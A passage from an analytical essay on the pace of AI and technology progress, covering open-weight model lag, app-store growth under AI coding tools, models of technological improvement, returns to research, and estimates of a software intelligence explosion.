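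The contest also leaves out much of what improves commercial models. Everyone trains on the same text, which rules out gains from better data, and these seem to have been larger than the gains from better recipes since 2019. The contest also involves no reinforcement learning. Some of the speedup comes from using the chips more fully, which reduces training time but not the number of operations. In separate analyses that counted only operations, Parker Whitfill and Hans Gundlach found that the compute needed to match GPT-2 has fallen by about 1.6× to 1.7× a year since 2019.

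OpenAI still seems to find such contests useful, since it has run one. Under the rules in *Record submissions*, entrants have ten minutes on eight H100 chips to train the best model they can.

### The lag of open-weight models

Donoho expected open research to narrow the gap with the leading companies, and quoted a Google employee's leaked remark that "we have no moat". The usual test of this prediction is how long open-weight models take to match the best closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private.

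*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) takes the best open-weight model's score on a general index and finds the first publicly available closed model that reached it. As of December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights in November, and it grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

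Other estimates use different tests. Epoch AI measured the average lag on the ECI, and its *Open-weight models* also gives an average lag for cybersecurity. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own cybersecurity tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares benchmarks with public questions to benchmarks with secret ones.

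| Source | Measure | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General index, December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | ECI, average for January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

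The longer lag on private benchmarks suggests that public scores overstate the ability of open-weight models, perhaps because their developers tune them to well-known tests. A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability when the best models are improving quickly. The four-month lag that Epoch AI found corresponded to 8 ECI points, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Raschka also notes that companies may have had private models that reached these scores earlier.

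Even a lag of eight to ten months means that capabilities spread fast, but not that volunteers produce them. Moonshot, Amazon and Z.ai are companies that spent heavily to train their models and then released the parameters. People who download a model can adapt it, but Recht points out that they can learn only so much from it without knowing what text it was trained on. An open-weight release can lack the shared data and code that Donoho considers essential.

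We would also expect a short lag if followers learn from leaders. Followers know which abilities are achievable, and they can train on the outputs of closed models, which is a form of distillation. American companies accuse Chinese developers of relying on it. Moonshot says that Kimi K3's gains came from its own changes to the model's design, and 佘 argues that K3.1 Pro's progress supports this, because it came after American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation. Outsiders can't easily settle the dispute, but on either account the open-weight models arrived second. The newsletter Interconnects describes them as in "perpetual catch-up", because closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible.

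The leading companies' progress despite their secrecy is hard to reconcile with Donoho's theory. He complained in 2023 that most of them had stopped sharing data and models, yet the frontier on Epoch AI's index has risen faster since late 2024 than before. The practices he describes may also work in private. A large company's researchers can share data and code with one another and compete on internal tests, with far more computing power than any volunteer has.

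## App markets and the economic results of fast software progress

Speedrun contestants improve one program against one measure, whereas in an app store thousands of people release different programs and customers decide which are worth using. Writers often cite app stores as evidence of rapid innovation because trying out an idea is cheap and quick. One person can write an app, offer it worldwide within days, read the first ratings almost immediately and publish a better version the next week, while developing a new drug takes 10 to 15 years.

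Most apps fail, but failure costs little. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) reports that, in data from Google's Play Store, about 23% of an average quarter's new apps had reached 10,000 installations and 7% had reached 100,000.

### The value of more attempts

The economists Timothy Bresnahan, Jason Davis and Pai-Ling Yin argue in *Economic Value Creation in Mobile Applications* (2014) that smartphone platforms made it cheap to invent and distribute apps, but that developers still had trouble getting customers to notice them. Yin, Davis and Yulia Muzyrya found in *Entrepreneurial Innovation* (2014) that game developers did best by making many different games, while makers of other apps did best by repeatedly improving one.

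Janßen and colleagues tried to measure how much the number of attempts matters. They studied the effects of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which made apps more expensive to develop and run when it took effect in May 2018. In their model, a developer expects an app to earn

r = ρ + ε

where ρ is what the app will really earn and ε is the developer's error. The developer launches the app if r exceeds the cost. When costs rise, the apps with the lowest r never appear. If developers predict well, few people would have used those apps anyway. If developers can't predict success at all, halving the number of launches also halves the number of hits.

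The data covered 4.1 million apps from 2016 to 2019. About a third of existing apps left the store, and launches fell by 47.2%. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell by nearly as much, which suggests that developers were poor at predicting which apps would succeed. Janßen and colleagues estimate that the drop in launches would eventually reduce consumers' benefit from apps by 32%.

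That estimate assumes that the GDPR caused the fall and that the fall would last, and both assumptions are doubtful. A response from the University of Oxford (2022) points out that the study had no control group and probably overestimates how many apps the law removed. A control group would be hard to find, because the law covers any app with European users. Launches also halved on Apple's App Store, but a general slump in app development could also explain that.

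Later figures suggest that launches recovered. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) counts over 120,000 new Play Store apps a month in mid-2020, a rate of over 360,000 a quarter, compared with about 200,000 a quarter before the GDPR in the earlier study. The two studies collected their data differently, but these numbers are hard to reconcile with a permanent halving. The finding about unpredictability is more secure because it depends less on why launches fell.

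### Judge's missing flood of software

In *Where's the Shovelware?* (September 2025), the programmer Mike Judge argued that if AI coding tools made developers as productive as many claimed, there should have been a flood of new apps, games and websites, including plenty of shovelware (carelessly made software). His charts of software releases showed no such flood.

Judge was enthusiastic about AI until he read a randomised trial by METR. Experienced open-source developers in the trial thought AI had made them 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. Judge, who had guessed that AI made him 25% faster, began timing his work with and without it. He found he would need another four months of data to get a statistically significant result.

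Searls (2025), in *I've got your shovelware right here*, objected that much of Judge's data stopped around March or April 2025, just when the tools were becoming useful. That objection turned out to be right. The research firm Sensor Tower estimates that the number of new apps a year in Apple's App Store fell 48% between 2016 and 2024, then rose 30% in 2025 to nearly 600,000 (Tilley 2026, *The Vibe Coding Effect?*). About 560,000 new apps were released in the first half of 2026, twice as many as in the same period of 2025 (Sellers 2026, *The number of new apps released in the App Store grew 30%*). At that pace, the total for 2026 will easily pass the 2016 record of 890,000 (TechSpot 2026).

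Other places where developers publish software grew less evenly. Demirer and colleagues found that new extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 in 2026. New Play Store apps recovered from 42,000 a month to 60,000 after years of decline. SourceForge, an older site for desktop programs, showed no acceleration. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) reports that developers sent 80% more batches of code to public projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. The usual increase had been 15%.

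Judge's test was reasonable, but he applied it too early. New software has since surged, so nobody can now cite a lack of it as evidence that AI coding tools don't work. Malo and colleagues warn that spam or changes in publishing rules could explain part of the growth in new code packages, so timing alone doesn't prove that AI caused the surge. But records of individual developers, described below, make AI the most likely main cause.

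### More apps without more users

People are barely using more apps than before. Mendes (2026) reports in *App Store added nearly as many new apps in H1 2026* that App Store downloads rose by only 2% while the number of new apps doubled. Demirer and colleagues added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months. The totals were flat or falling on the Apple, Google and Chrome stores. On Apple's store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025.

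Demirer and colleagues conclude that the extra apps are not giving people better choices either, because so few of them find even a small audience. This may be slightly too strong. If the number of apps launched doubles and the share of them that reach ten ratings falls from 21% to 14%, the number that reach ten ratings still rises by a third. Those apps might suit their users better than earlier apps did, even if total usage stays the same.

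Opinions also differ on app quality. A MacStories reviewer writes in *Coding Agents Are Reshaping the App Store* that the mix of good and bad apps sent to the site for review has not become meaningfully worse. But developers who send their work to a reviewer probably care more about it than most, and the reviewer concedes that the site may be insulated from the worst apps.

The GDPR study's reasoning might have led us to expect many more hits from many more attempts. One explanation for the shortfall is that the extra attempts are worse. TechSpot reports that people with little or no coding experience are making most of the new apps, whereas professional developers drove the earlier boom. Success may have been easier to predict for apps made in an afternoon than for the apps that professionals nearly launched in 2018. Another explanation is that customers have limited attention, as Bresnahan,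 Davis and Yin suggested. Demirer and colleagues can't tell these explanations apart. They also had barely a year of data on apps made with coding agents, so some of those apps may still succeed.

Spending on apps has grown moderately, largely because people are paying for AI apps. *App Store-Umsätze* (Schwarzenbach, 2026) reports Sensor Tower's estimates that worldwide revenue from apps other than games was $24.4 billion in the second quarter of 2026, up 14.6% from a year earlier. Generative AI apps were the main source of this growth. Revenue from mobile games fell 4.5% to $19.2 billion. Together these figures imply that total app revenue grew about 5%.

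| Measure | Period, compared with a year earlier | Yearly factor | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public code changes credited to AI tools | September 2026 | 19.8× | Malo and colleagues |
| New apps, Apple's App Store | first half of 2026 | 2.0× | Mendes |
| Batches of code sent to public GitHub projects | first quarter of 2026 | 1.80× | Malo and colleagues |
| Revenue, all mobile apps and games | second quarter of 2026 | 1.05× | Schwarzenbach |
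| Downloads, Apple's App Store | first half of 2026 | 1.02× | Mendes |

### Why much more code becomes only a few more releases

Demirer and colleagues also followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, because many developers who seem not to use AI may use it privately. The table shows how much each kind of output had grown 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved set of changes, a pull request asks a project to accept changes, and a release is a version published for users.

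| Output | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside the developer | All AI tools together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 3.3× | 8.4× | 17.3× |
| Commits | 1.4× | 2.1× | 2.8× |
| Pull requests | 1.1× | 1.7× | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | 1.1× | 1.3× | 1.5× |
| Releases | 1.1× | 1.2× | 1.3× |

These are one-off gains from adopting a tool, not yearly factors. People may also adopt a new tool just when they are about to work harder, which would exaggerate its effect. To check this, Demirer and colleagues looked at developers who had started using Docker, a popular tool without AI, and found a lasting rise in commits of 23%, compared with 109% for agents that work alongside the developer. The gains among early users of Claude Code, one of these agents, also rose sharply after Anthropic released a better model, Claude Opus 4.5. Better models therefore seem to make developers more productive.

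METR's trial found the opposite effect, but it tested early-2025 tools with experienced developers who knew their projects well. It also measured how long tasks took, whereas Demirer and colleagues counted output. Most other studies of AI at work, in fields such as customer support and writing, have found gains of 15% to 50% on particular tasks.

The gains shrink at each step from code to release because people still have to do part of the work. Demirer and colleagues estimate how easily extra output from one stage can replace human effort at the next. In a simplified form of their model, each stage produces

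Y = (0.75 × X⁻³ + 0.25 × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where X is the output of the previous stage, H is human effort, and both equal 1 before anyone uses AI. If X grows without limit while H stays at 1, Y rises only to 1.59. There are five such stages between lines of code and releases, so even unlimited free code would raise releases by only about 9%.

Agents that work alongside developers have already exceeded that limit, with 20% more releases, because they also do some of the later work. But some of that work involves more than programming. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) lists what Apple requires before it will publish even a simple app, including security certificates, screenshots, a privacy policy, compliance forms and a review that often takes several days.

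The Craft suite is an extreme example of how much code can be written before a product is usable. Malo and colleagues describe how its developers and their AI agents wrote 2.6 million lines of code in 12 days for 12 applications meant to replace programs such as Photoshop and Excel. In the project's own plans, the applications have a median rating of 50% ready for real work.

Companies can also use AI to build private tools, which don't appear in app store figures. Malo and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey in which 32% of respondents said their organisation had skipped at least one software purchase because it could build what it needed with coding agents. National accounts don't yet show a shift from buying software to building it. Packaged software rose from 46.3% of American software investment in 2022 to 49.6% in 2025, while software that companies wrote for themselves fell from 14.0%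 to 13.3%. However, the accounts value a company's own software by what it pays its developers, so an increase in what the same staff can build wouldn't show up in them.

### Slow adoption or missing capability

User counts measure how widely AI has spread, not how capable it is. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that active users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. A product can gain users because it is cheaper, better known or easier to use, and a capable model can have few users if it is expensive or its developer has not released it.

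The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that AI's economic effects will take decades, even if its capabilities improve quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing useful products, and the slower process of people and organisations changing how they work. Factories, for example, took about 40 years to benefit fully from electricity, because owners had to redesign their buildings and production lines around it. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that the number of users can overstate how much people use AI. They cite a 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but so rarely that it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

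Others expect capable agents to shorten this process. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that models at the time took a lot of work to fit into a business, but that a company could use a sufficiently capable agent much like a new remote employee. Companies might therefore adopt such agents before they had finished reorganising around weaker ones. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel goes further, arguing that adoption is slow mostly because AI still lacks the necessary capabilities. In his view, an AI that could do a new employee's job would be easier to take on than a person, since it could read all of a company's documents within minutes and managers could copy it once it had learned the work.

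This disagreement affects how to interpret the market evidence. Modest economic results are weak evidence of how capable AI is if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, but if Patel is right, they show that AI still lacks important abilities, however well it scores on tests.

The software evidence supports part of each view. Apple's review process and customers' limited attention would slow even a perfect programmer, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But part of the delay in releasing software comes from work that models do badly, such as judging whether a product is good enough. Better agents have already reduced this part of the delay.

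Fast adoption is also easier in software, because programmers like new tools, can test the results easily and face little regulation. If even they turned 17 times as much code into only 1.3 times as many releases, other industries will probably take longer to benefit from AI at its present level of ability. But Demirer and colleagues published these estimates in May 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, so the estimates may understate what the newest agents can do.

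## Models of why some technologies improve faster than others

Electric motors improve 1.03× a year, and optical transmission improves 1.92×. Some researchers try to explain this difference by how a technology's parts fit together, and others by how much research each improvement needs. Slow adoption can explain why better technology takes years to affect the economy, but not why some technologies improve faster than others.

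### Parts that depend on one another

A car with a more powerful engine may also need a bigger radiator and stronger brakes, so the new engine is worth having only if the changes are an improvement overall. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009; final version 2011) presents a mathematical model of this problem.

In their model, a technology has many components, each with its own cost. Changing one component forces changes in a group of d components, counting itself. They call d the design complexity. Each attempt at an improvement has three steps:

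1. Pick a component at random.
2. Draw new random costs for it and for the d − 1 components that depend on it.
3. Keep the new versions if they cost less in total than the old ones. Otherwise, go back to the old ones.

The simplest case is a single component whose possible costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If its current cost is c, a random new version is cheaper with probability c, and a cheaper version costs half as much on average. Each attempt therefore lowers the cost by about c × c/2. Each improvement makes the next one harder to find, so after a large number of attempts m, the cost is proportional to 1/m.

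When d components have to change together, their new costs must add up to less than the old total. The chance of this is proportional to c^(γd), where γ is the difficulty of improving a single component. (In the example above γ is 1, and a higher γ means that cheap versions are rarer.) A success still lowers the cost by an amount proportional to c, so

dc/dm = −K × c^(γd + 1)

where K is a constant. The solution, after many attempts, is that c is proportional to m^(−1/(γd)). The table shows what happens for γ = 1 if the total number of attempts rises a thousandfold. The last column assumes that this takes 20 years.

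| Design complexity (d) | Fall in cost | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000× | 1.41× |
| 2 | 32× | 1.19× |
| 3 | 10× | 1.12× |
| 5 | 4× | 1.07× |

With the same number of attempts, a technology with independent parts improves as fast as Moore's law, while one with interdependent parts (d = 5) improves about as fast as the energy batteries store per kilogram.

The formula also gives an experience curve if cumulative production is used as a proxy for attempts. With γd = 3, each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by 21%, which is close to the learning rates of both solar modules and rocket launches. As with any experience curve, the yearly rate of cost decline also depends on how quickly attempts accumulate.

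The total number of components does not affect the long-run exponent, so a machine with many parts can improve quickly if few of them interact. But in real designs some components affect many others, and these can become bottlenecks. The parts that are easy to change get cheaper until the hardest one accounts for most of the cost. In simulations with a single bottleneck, the cost stays flat for long periods and then drops suddenly, whereas several equally bad bottlenecks give steadier progress. This could be one reason most algorithms improve in one or two jumps while chips have improved smoothly, though nobody seems to have tested it.

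McNerney and his coauthors point out that real engineers use science and experience to choose promising changes instead of trying them at random, and can redesign a product so that fewer parts interact. The model is also hard to test because nobody records the number of attempts, and γ is difficult to measure separately from d.

### Why smaller chips gain more than bigger engines

In *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, Basnet and Magee (2016) added the physics of size to this model. Halving every dimension of a transistor allows about eight times as much computation per second in the same volume, because more transistors fit and each one switches faster. Combustion engines improve as they get larger, since they lose relatively less heat, but doubling their dimensions at most doubles their power per unit of volume. The same small percentage change in size therefore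 improves a chip about three times as much as an engine.

Their formula for the improvement rate is

k = K × s/d

where K is how fast useful ideas accumulate across all technologies, s is the strength of the size effect (3 for chips and at most 1 for engines) and d is again the number of interacting components. In their simulation, new ideas come from combining old ones. If every idea has one chance a year to combine with another and a quarter of the combinations work, the pool of ideas grows by 12.5% a year. Progress stalls if inventors run out of basic principles to combine, until science supplies new ones.

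Chips have improved about seven times as fast as combustion engines. If the size effect accounts for a factor of three, fewer interactions between parts would have to account for the remaining factor of about 2.3. Basnet and Magee take a plausible explanation from the engineer Daniel Whitney. Chips process information at very low power, so designers can isolate the parts of a circuit from one another. Engines and motors handle a lot of power, so their parts must match closely, and side effects such as waste heat spread through the machine. But Basnet and Magee concede that two technologies are not a rigorous test, and they think checking the size effect would require at least ten.

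*Artifact interactions retard technological improvement* (Basnet and Magee, 2017) tests the effect of interactions on more technologies. This required a measure of d that would work for anything from batteries to scanners. Basnet and Magee read 60 patents to find words that inventors use when one part of a design causes trouble for another, and chose six: "prevent", "undesirable", "requirement", "failure", "disadvantage" and "overcome". They then counted these words in about 100 of the most-cited patents in each of 27 technologies.

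Technologies with fewer of these words tended to improve faster. The correlation between the improvement rate and the inverse of the word count was 0.56, and it stayed between 0.41 and 0.81 in repeated tests on random halves of the sample. Aircraft patents had the most of these words, and CT scanner patents had the fewest.

A correlation of 0.56 accounts for about 31% of the variation in improvement rates, so the size effect and other causes could explain much of the rest. The word count is a rough measure of interactions. Aircraft patents may mention failure often because crashes kill people, and strict safety standards could slow progress even if the parts interacted very little. The result supports the theory, but it doesn't show that interactions cause slow progress.

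### The cost and duration of a trial

In McNerney's model, quick trials give a technology a head start but not a higher yearly rate of improvement, so software's quicker trials would not explain why it improves faster. NanoGPT speedrun contestants can test a change in under two minutes for less than a dollar, while a drug takes 10 to 15 years to develop and costs billions of dollars. But if a team keeps making attempts at the same pace, its total number of attempts rises by 10% between the end of its tenth year and the end of its eleventh, whether each attempt takes a minute or a month. Cost therefore falls by the same percentage in both cases.

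A permanently higher rate requires the number of trials to keep growing. Computing has an unusual advantage because better chips make the next trial cheaper. The performance per dollar of AI chips has been growing by 1.49× a year, so a fixed budget buys 1.49× as many trials of a given size each year. If γd is 3, this growth alone would improve a design by 1.14× a year. By contrast, the cost of developing a drug has risen by 5.5% a year since 2010.

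Short trials probably help more than the model suggests, because people learn from each result before choosing what to try next. A speedrun contestant can do this many times a day. A drug company can run many trials at once, but it may wait years for results that can guide its next design. The results also have to be informative, which is often the harder problem in drug research.

### Where large training runs break the analogy

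If these models are right, AI should improve quickly wherever developers can test changes cheaply and separately. Nobody has measured the design complexity of an AI model, but the components clearly interact. The gains from separate changes overlap, and new optimisers work well only with the right training settings, so AI is unlikely to have the ideal design complexity of 1.

The models fit the largest training runs badly. Training costs at the frontier have risen by 3.5× a year, so a fixed budget buys fewer full-size runs each year. Each run also combines many changes, and a company that has spent months on it can't easily undo the ones that didn't help. In McNerney's model, by contrast, rejecting a bad change requires nothing beyond the attempt.

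Companies avoid most of this expense by testing changes on smaller models. For example, OpenAI accurately predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of its training compute (Eth and Davidson, 2025, *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*). But predicting how one design will perform at a larger scale is easier than finding which of many new designs will perform best there, especially since some of the most important improvements in AI have helped more as compute increased. We should therefore expect faster progress on changes whose benefits appear in small models than on changes that only help large ones.

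### More researchers for the same progress

Basnet and Magee's model also assumes that inventors make more attempts as the pool of ideas grows. Without that assumption, growth would slow. In practice, someone has to fund the extra attempts, and their cost can rise very quickly.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, published in 2020 by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, provides the best-known evidence that research productivity has fallen. It defines research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the number of researchers working on it, and finds declines for chips, drugs and crops. Keeping up with Moore's law took about 18 times as many researchers in the mid-2010s as in the early 1970s.

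Economists often describe this with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995, a fuller form of the one for the speedrun:

growth rate of A = θ × I^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the level of the technology, I is research effort, θ is a constant, and β again measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The parameter λ measures how well researchers work in parallel, and is below 1 if ten researchers achieve less than ten times as much as one.

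If effort and technology both grow at steady rates, I^λ × A^(−β) has to stay constant, so λ times the growth rate of effort must equal β times the growth rate of the technology. The ratio of the two growth rates is then the return to research effort:

r = λ/β = growth of technology / growth of effort

r can be high even when research productivity is falling. As chip research grew 18-fold, a little over four doublings, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times, so r was roughly 5. Tom Davidson estimates a similar r of 5 to 7 for computing per dollar. He and Eth warn that this estimate may be too high, because some of the gains it attributes to research came from mass production.

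The American economy as a whole has a much lower r. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) reports that total factor productivity grew by 1.41% a year from 1948 to 2014 while research effort grew by 5.15%, a ratio of 0.27. Bloom's estimate was about 0.32.

Erdil and his coauthors also found a serious weakness in the evidence for the whole economy. Research effort and productivity both rose so steadily that 66 years of data provide only about as much information for separating λ from β as three independent observations would. They could not rule out that λ was zero, which would implausibly mean that extra research had no effect on productivity. Guzey and colleagues had already argued that Bloom's results depend too much on how he measured research effort, especially for chips.

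If we measure research effort by the number of attempts, McNerney's model gives r = 1/(γd), or s/(γd) with Basnet and Magee's size effect. Without the size effect and with γ = 1, r cannot exceed 1, because d is at least 1. A technology with an r above 1 must have a favourable size effect, as chips do, or many good ideas that are easy to find.

### Returns to software research

Erdil and his coauthors estimated r for five kinds of software. The ranges are 90% intervals, except for the chess program Stockfish, which has a standard error.

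| Field | Yearly factor | r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 1.55× | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 |
| Linear programming | 1.12× | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |
| Computer vision | 2.5× | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2.1× | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| SAT solvers | 1.41× | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |

A technology can have a high r without improving quickly. Linear programming software improved by only 1.12× a year, but its r is about 1 because its research community also grew slowly.

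Stockfish has by far the best data, with its strength recorded on 255 dates. Simply dividing the two growth rates gives an r of 2.4, nearly three times the estimate from the full statistical model. For each of the other four fields, Erdil and his coauthors had only one average rate of progress, and they measured effort by the number of people publishing papers.

The estimate for SAT solvers looks too high. Erdil and his coauthors took a finding that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware and combined it with Moore's law to get a doubling every two years. But Koch and colleagues found that 20 years of new hardware made an old integer-programming solver only 20 times faster, not the 1,000 times that doubling every two years would give. If SAT solvers gained equally little from hardware, their r would be less than half as large.

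The Stockfish estimate measures research effort by the number of automated tests that volunteers' computers ran each day, which is closer to computing power than to human thought. It may therefore be a poor guide to what would happen if a project had many more researchers but no more computers.

*GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the economy, uses an r of 1.25 for software, based on the work of Erdil and his coauthors. It allows for roughly tenfold uncertainty in one of the two numbers in that ratio, so the true r could easily be above or below 1.

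### When AI does the research

Whether r is above or below 1 matters most if AI systems take over AI research. Doubling the software's efficiency would then let a company run twice as many of these systems on the same chips, whereas better software doesn't increase the number of human researchers.

Eth and Davidson illustrate this with one AI system that writes one research paper a month. Suppose doubling the system's efficiency takes two papers, and therefore two months. The company can then run two copies. If the next doubling needs six papers, the two copies take three months, and progress slows. If it needs only three, they take a month and a half, and progress speeds up.

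More generally, each doubling of software requires total research effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. The workforce also doubles each time, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r)/2 times as long as the one before. The table shows how long successive doublings would take if the first took 30 days.

| r | Each doubling compared with the last | First four doublings, in days |
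|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | 30, 40, 54, 73 |
| 1 | equally long | 30, 30, 30, 30 |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 30, 27, 24, 21 |
| 3 | 0.63 times as long | 30, 19, 12, 7.5 |

With an r of 3, the doubling times add up to less than three months even for an infinite number of doublings. Infinite improvement is impossible, so r would have to fall as software approached its physical limits. The table also leaves out the inefficiency of many researchers working at once, which would bring every row closer to the one for r = 1. Even with an r of 0.7, software would become about 30 times better in the first year.

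Eth and Davidson's best guess is that r for AI software is currently between 1 and 4. They start from estimates for areas like computer vision, then raise them to include new abilities and improvements made after the main stage of training. They also calculate an r of about 4 for algorithms in general by dividing Sherry and Thompson's median improvement of 28% a year by 7% yearly growth in the number of programmers and computer science graduates. But the 28% rate is for problems of size one billion. The same calculation gives about 2 for problems of size one million and slightly less than 1 for problems of size 1,000, so it is very weak evidence that r is above 1.

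### Limits from computing power and training time

All these estimates come from periods when researchers gained computing power every year. AI systems that do research could multiply much faster than chips, and they would still need chips for experiments. Eth and Davidson therefore lower their guess for r to between 0.5 and 2 for the case where computing power stays fixed.

Eth and Davidson ask whether growing computing power made past software advances, such as the Transformer, possible. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that it largely did, since the Transformer's measured advantage over older designs grew with training compute. With fixed compute, that source of progress would disappear, which is a good reason to favour the lower part of Eth and Davidson's range.

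They also give reasons why fixed compute might not stop progress. More efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs, and AI researchers could catch mistakes before running an experiment or stop it once the answer was clear. Some improvements, such as better instructions or tools for an existing model, need little compute. Training time is a separate obstacle, because the largest models take months to train and can't help with research until training ends. Companies could use some of the efficiency gains to shorten training, but that would leave less for making models more capable.

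Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, put these considerations into a model. It starts when AI can replace every researcher at a company with 30 equally able copies that each think 30 times as fast. Research input is

R = L^α × C^(1 − α)

where L is the labour of AI researchers, C is the compute available for experiments and α is the importance of labour. (Constants are left out.) With compute fixed, r becomes λα/β. Suppose r is 1.4 when labour and compute grow together. If they matter equally, α is 0.5, and r falls to 0.7 once compute stops growing. The same software could then go from accelerating to slowing down.

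Davidson and Houlden's median estimate of r with fixed compute is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They think software progress would initially become 2 to 32 times faster, and give about a 60% chance that it would then keep accelerating. They also give a 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress in under a year, and a 20% chance of more than ten years. They describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in the exact numbers.

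Davidson and Houlden's formula assumes that enough extra labour can always make up for a shortage of compute, which may be too optimistic. Demirer and colleagues found that in software development, human work at later stages limited the benefit of extra code. If AI research depends on compute for experiments as much as software releases depend on people, a shortage of compute would limit progress however many AI researchers a company had. Davidson and Houlden also assume that nobody pauses the work to check that the new systems are safe.

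### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reported in October 2026 that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its own progress from using AI. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. The company attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organisational investment.

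In November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that AI systems helping to improve themselves had been a major factor in the quality and rapid release of the Gemini 4 models. Google released four of these models in just over five weeks. In *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, Faisal (2026) reports that the AI systems help to design models, tune settings, generate training data and find errors. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs without people.

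Both accounts could be true. Chip companies needed 18 times as many researchers to keep Moore's law on pace, and AI assistance could likewise be essential to Google DeepMind's progress without making it faster. Releasing several versions of a model in quick succession doesn't show that capability is rising more quickly. The October account is better evidence about the rate of progress because it relies on a measured index, while the November one is an executive's judgement of his own company's products.

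We can't tell from either account whether r is above 1. The feedback that Eth and Davidson describe becomes strong only when AI does nearly all of the research, and in October people were still involved in most of Google DeepMind's code changes.

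## Whether theory-led or tinkering-led fields advance faster

In McNerney's model, inventors try changes at random, but real engineers can often use science to choose changes that are likely to work. Progress is theory-led if people derive designs from scientific understanding, and tinkering-led if trial and error comes before understanding. Developers have improved language models mostly by tinkering, so it would help forecasters to know whether tinkering-led fields tend to advance faster or slower than theory-led ones.

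### Science first, practice first, or both

Vannevar Bush, who ran American military research during the Second World War, made the best-known case for science coming first. His agency supported work on radar, early computers and the atomic bomb. The New Atlantis (2020) quotes his view that such advances were possible "only because we had a large backlog of scientific data" from prewar basic research, which is done without a particular use in mind. In 1945 Bush used this argument to ask the government to fund basic science. The atomic bomb is a strong example, because nobody would have found a nuclear chain reaction by trying one material after another.

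The biochemist Terence Kealey argues that new technology grows mostly out of older technology. The science writer Matt Ridley agrees that practice usually comes before theory. The standard example is the steam engine, since Thomas Newcomen built a working one in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot began the science of thermodynamics. Nassim Taleb, who writes about risk, argues that tinkerers can do well without being able to predict which attempt will succeed, if failures do little harm and a rare success is very valuable.

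The economic historian Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, takes a middle position. He distinguishes knowing how to do something from knowing why it works. People can invent things they don't understand, but then struggle to improve them because they can't tell which variations are hopeless. Mokyr thinks earlier bursts of invention faded for this reason, and that the Industrial Revolution kept going because understanding grew along with practice.

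### Project Hindsight and TRACES

Two studies sponsored by American government agencies in the 1960s reached opposite conclusions about where inventions come from. The Defense Department's Project Hindsight compared weapons systems with their predecessors and identified 710 research "events" behind the improvements. It classed 91% as technology and 9% as science, including only 0.3% from science not aimed at any particular need. The National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, then sponsored TRACES. It followed the history of a few innovations, including the contraceptive pill and the video recorder, and found that about 70% of the key events came from research without a practical mission.

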